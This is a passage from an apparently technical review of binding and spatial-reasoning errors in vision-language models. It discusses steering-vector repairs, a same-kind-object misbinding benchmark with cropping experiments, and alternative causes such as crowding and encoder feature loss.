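The directions also worked on images and arrangements other than those they were learned from. Directions learned from What'sUp photographs corrected 48% of Qwen2-VL-2B's left-right failures on COCO, and directions learned on COCO corrected 47%. Directions learned from left-right arrangements corrected 33% of the above-below failures, compared with 35% for those learned from above-below arrangements, even though the left-right probe classified vertical positions correctly only 60% of the time. However, the results for random directions varied between runs, from 14.3% of the above-below failures corrected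 in one run to 1.9% in another.

The edit may not work by making objects' labels more distinct. In the paper's formula, it adds the same vector to every image token, which doesn't increase the difference between tokens on the left and right. If the code does the same, the benefit must come from how later layers respond to the shift, and it might not involve clearer position information. An edit that enlarged each token's own position component would test the identifier explanation more directly.

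Cui and colleagues asked every question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and counted an item as correct only if both answers were correct. A model that always chose the first option would fail every item, however well it represented the layout. In some of the corrected failures, a stronger visual signal may therefore have overcome a bias toward one option.

Larger models made few errors on this task. Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 268 of 279 items, and the edit corrected 3 of its 11 errors. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 434 of 440, and the edit corrected 4 of its 6 errors. The evidence from amplification therefore mainly concerns the smaller models. Cui and colleagues don't report whether position was harder to read in the photographs that the models got wrong, so they don't test the premise that identifiers are weaker where errors occur.

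### Objects of the same kind

Both repair experiments used tasks in which a place could correct the answer. Xu and colleagues instead measured how often models confuse objects with one another, using their August 2026 benchmark of groups of three to six objects of the same kind. They tested seven models with 9,580 questions, which ask for the colour at a given position, the position of a given colour, an object's neighbour, or whether a statement about one object is true. They count a wrong answer as misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the group.

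The five open-weight models made such errors in 19.8% of cases on average. The two commercial models made fewer, at 5.8% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 9.3% for Qwen3-VL-Plus. In every model, 77% to 85% of these errors came from the object next to the right one, compared with roughly 60% for random choices within the groups.

The questions may contribute to this excess of errors from neighbours. A question such as "What colour is the car to the right of the red car?" always names a car next to the target, so if a model repeats "red", its error counts as coming from a neighbour. Questions of this kind make up about a quarter of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues measured distance by order in the row, so the results don't show whether closeness in the image matters.

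To test whether the other objects caused the errors, they cropped the image to the target, with a 15% margin on each side, and asked for the colour of the object shown. The table covers the 4,261 questions that ask for the colour of one particular object.

| Model | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, cropped | Misbinding, full image | Misbinding, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9% | 68.1% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
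| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 62.2% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.0% | 69.6% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.6% | 69.4% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.9% | 66.7% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2% | 71.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 71.5% | 71.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping greatly reduced misbinding in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniCPM-V-2.6, and reduced it somewhat in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, the change was within the margin of error. Misbinding rose slightly in the two commercial models, and Xu and colleagues suggest that lost context or changes in scale may explain the increase.

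The misbinding rates for cropped images are surprisingly high, given that these images show little more than one object. Coincidental matches between colour names may explain most of this misbinding. If a model calls a silver car white, and another car in the original group is white, the answer counts as misbinding even though the white car is no longer in view. A crop can also include a piece of an overlapping neighbour, so the cropped rate is only a rough estimate of how many apparent binding errors are mistakes about colour. By this estimate, about 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 34 points of misbinding depended on the other objects. The two commercial models misbound no more often on the full image than on the crop, and much of their remaining misbinding may therefore not be a failure of binding.

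All seven models were also wrong on about three in ten questions when the target was nearly alone. These errors can't come from choosing the wrong object. They may come from how the models perceive colour, from cropping or from disagreement about colour names. Identifiers wouldn't help with any of these problems.

Xu and colleagues also asked the open-weight models to list the objects and their colours from left to right before answering. Like pointing, this makes the model write out an index. Misbinding fell from 14.0% to 9.7% in InternVL3-8B and from 19.0% to 15.5% in MiniCPM-V-2.6, and both became slightly more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B became slightly less accurate, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell 23 points. The prompt is longer and more complicated, so a weak model may have failed to follow it.

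### Other causes

If the vision encoder loses the combination of colour and shape, no identifier can recover it. Huang and colleagues proposed a way to measure such losses by probing the output of vision transformers, but Assouel and colleagues don't report such a test on the encoders of the models they repaired. Alternatively, the encoder might keep the features but lose the information about which patches belong to which object. The experiment with identical cars suggests this, because the later layers of DINOv2 increasingly grouped the cars by type.

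Splitting up the image improves accuracy, as interference in the encoder would predict. In a visual analogy task, *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* compared one image of three pairs of shapes with three separate images of one pair each. GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85% of trials with the single image and in all trials with separate ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the relations between the shapes rose from 88% to 98%. The language model still had the same six shapes in its context, so separate encoding may have prevented them from mixing. But the split also let the model identify each pair by which image it was in, so better identifiers would explain the result equally well.

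A model could also have a sound index and still give the wrong answer. Cui and colleagues found signs of this when they asked Gemma to reason step by step about the COCO photographs. Gemma's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 46.4%, and it often described the layout correctly but then attached the result to the wrong object. In one case, it wrote that the giraffe was above the bird, then answered "above" to a question about the bird. Stronger position information wouldn't correct this error, because the model already had the layout right. The same prompt raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy to 75.2%, more than amplification did at the single strength used, so many of that model's failures could also be fixed without changing the image tokens.

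Binding errors might also arise because the identifiers are crowded together, as has been proposed for text. Crowding would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that neighbours were overrepresented in the errors. It would also fit the drop in Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on high-entropy images from 99% with nine objects to 79% with sixteen. But repeated features could also have caused that drop, since the sixteen objects had only nine colours and nine shapes among them. Crowding alone can't explain the gap between high-entropy and low-entropy images, which contain the same number of objects in the same places.

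Crowding and shared features could work together, as position and content seem to do in long lists of text. A model might always have imprecise position labels and use content to choose among nearby objects. Content would compensate for the imprecise labels when the objects are distinct but not when they share features, so the model would make errors on shared-feature images even if its labels were equally precise for both kinds of image. This explanation fits the behavioural results as well as Assouel and colleagues' does, but it attributes the difference between the two kinds of image to the content and not to the identifiers.

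Researchers could compare these explanations using only the trials that a model gets wrong. They would decode a place from the last token's activations just before the model retrieves a colour, then supply the correct place as in the repair.

| Cause of the error | Place decoded from the last token | Effect of supplying the right place |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost the object's features | The missing object's place | Little or none |
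| The label is blurred | A blend of several places | Accuracy rises |
| The model chose the wrong object | The place of the object it names | Accuracy rises |
| Retrieval fails despite a good label | The missing object's place | Little or none |
| The labels are crowded | The missing object's place or one nearby | A partial gain, with errors on neighbours |

A probe on the missing object's image tokens would test whether the model lost the object's features or failed to retrieve them. If only retrieval failed, the colour and shape should still be readable from those tokens. The low-entropy images suit this test because each combination of colour and shape occurs once, so a wrong answer made from the image's own features points to a single object whose position the researchers know.
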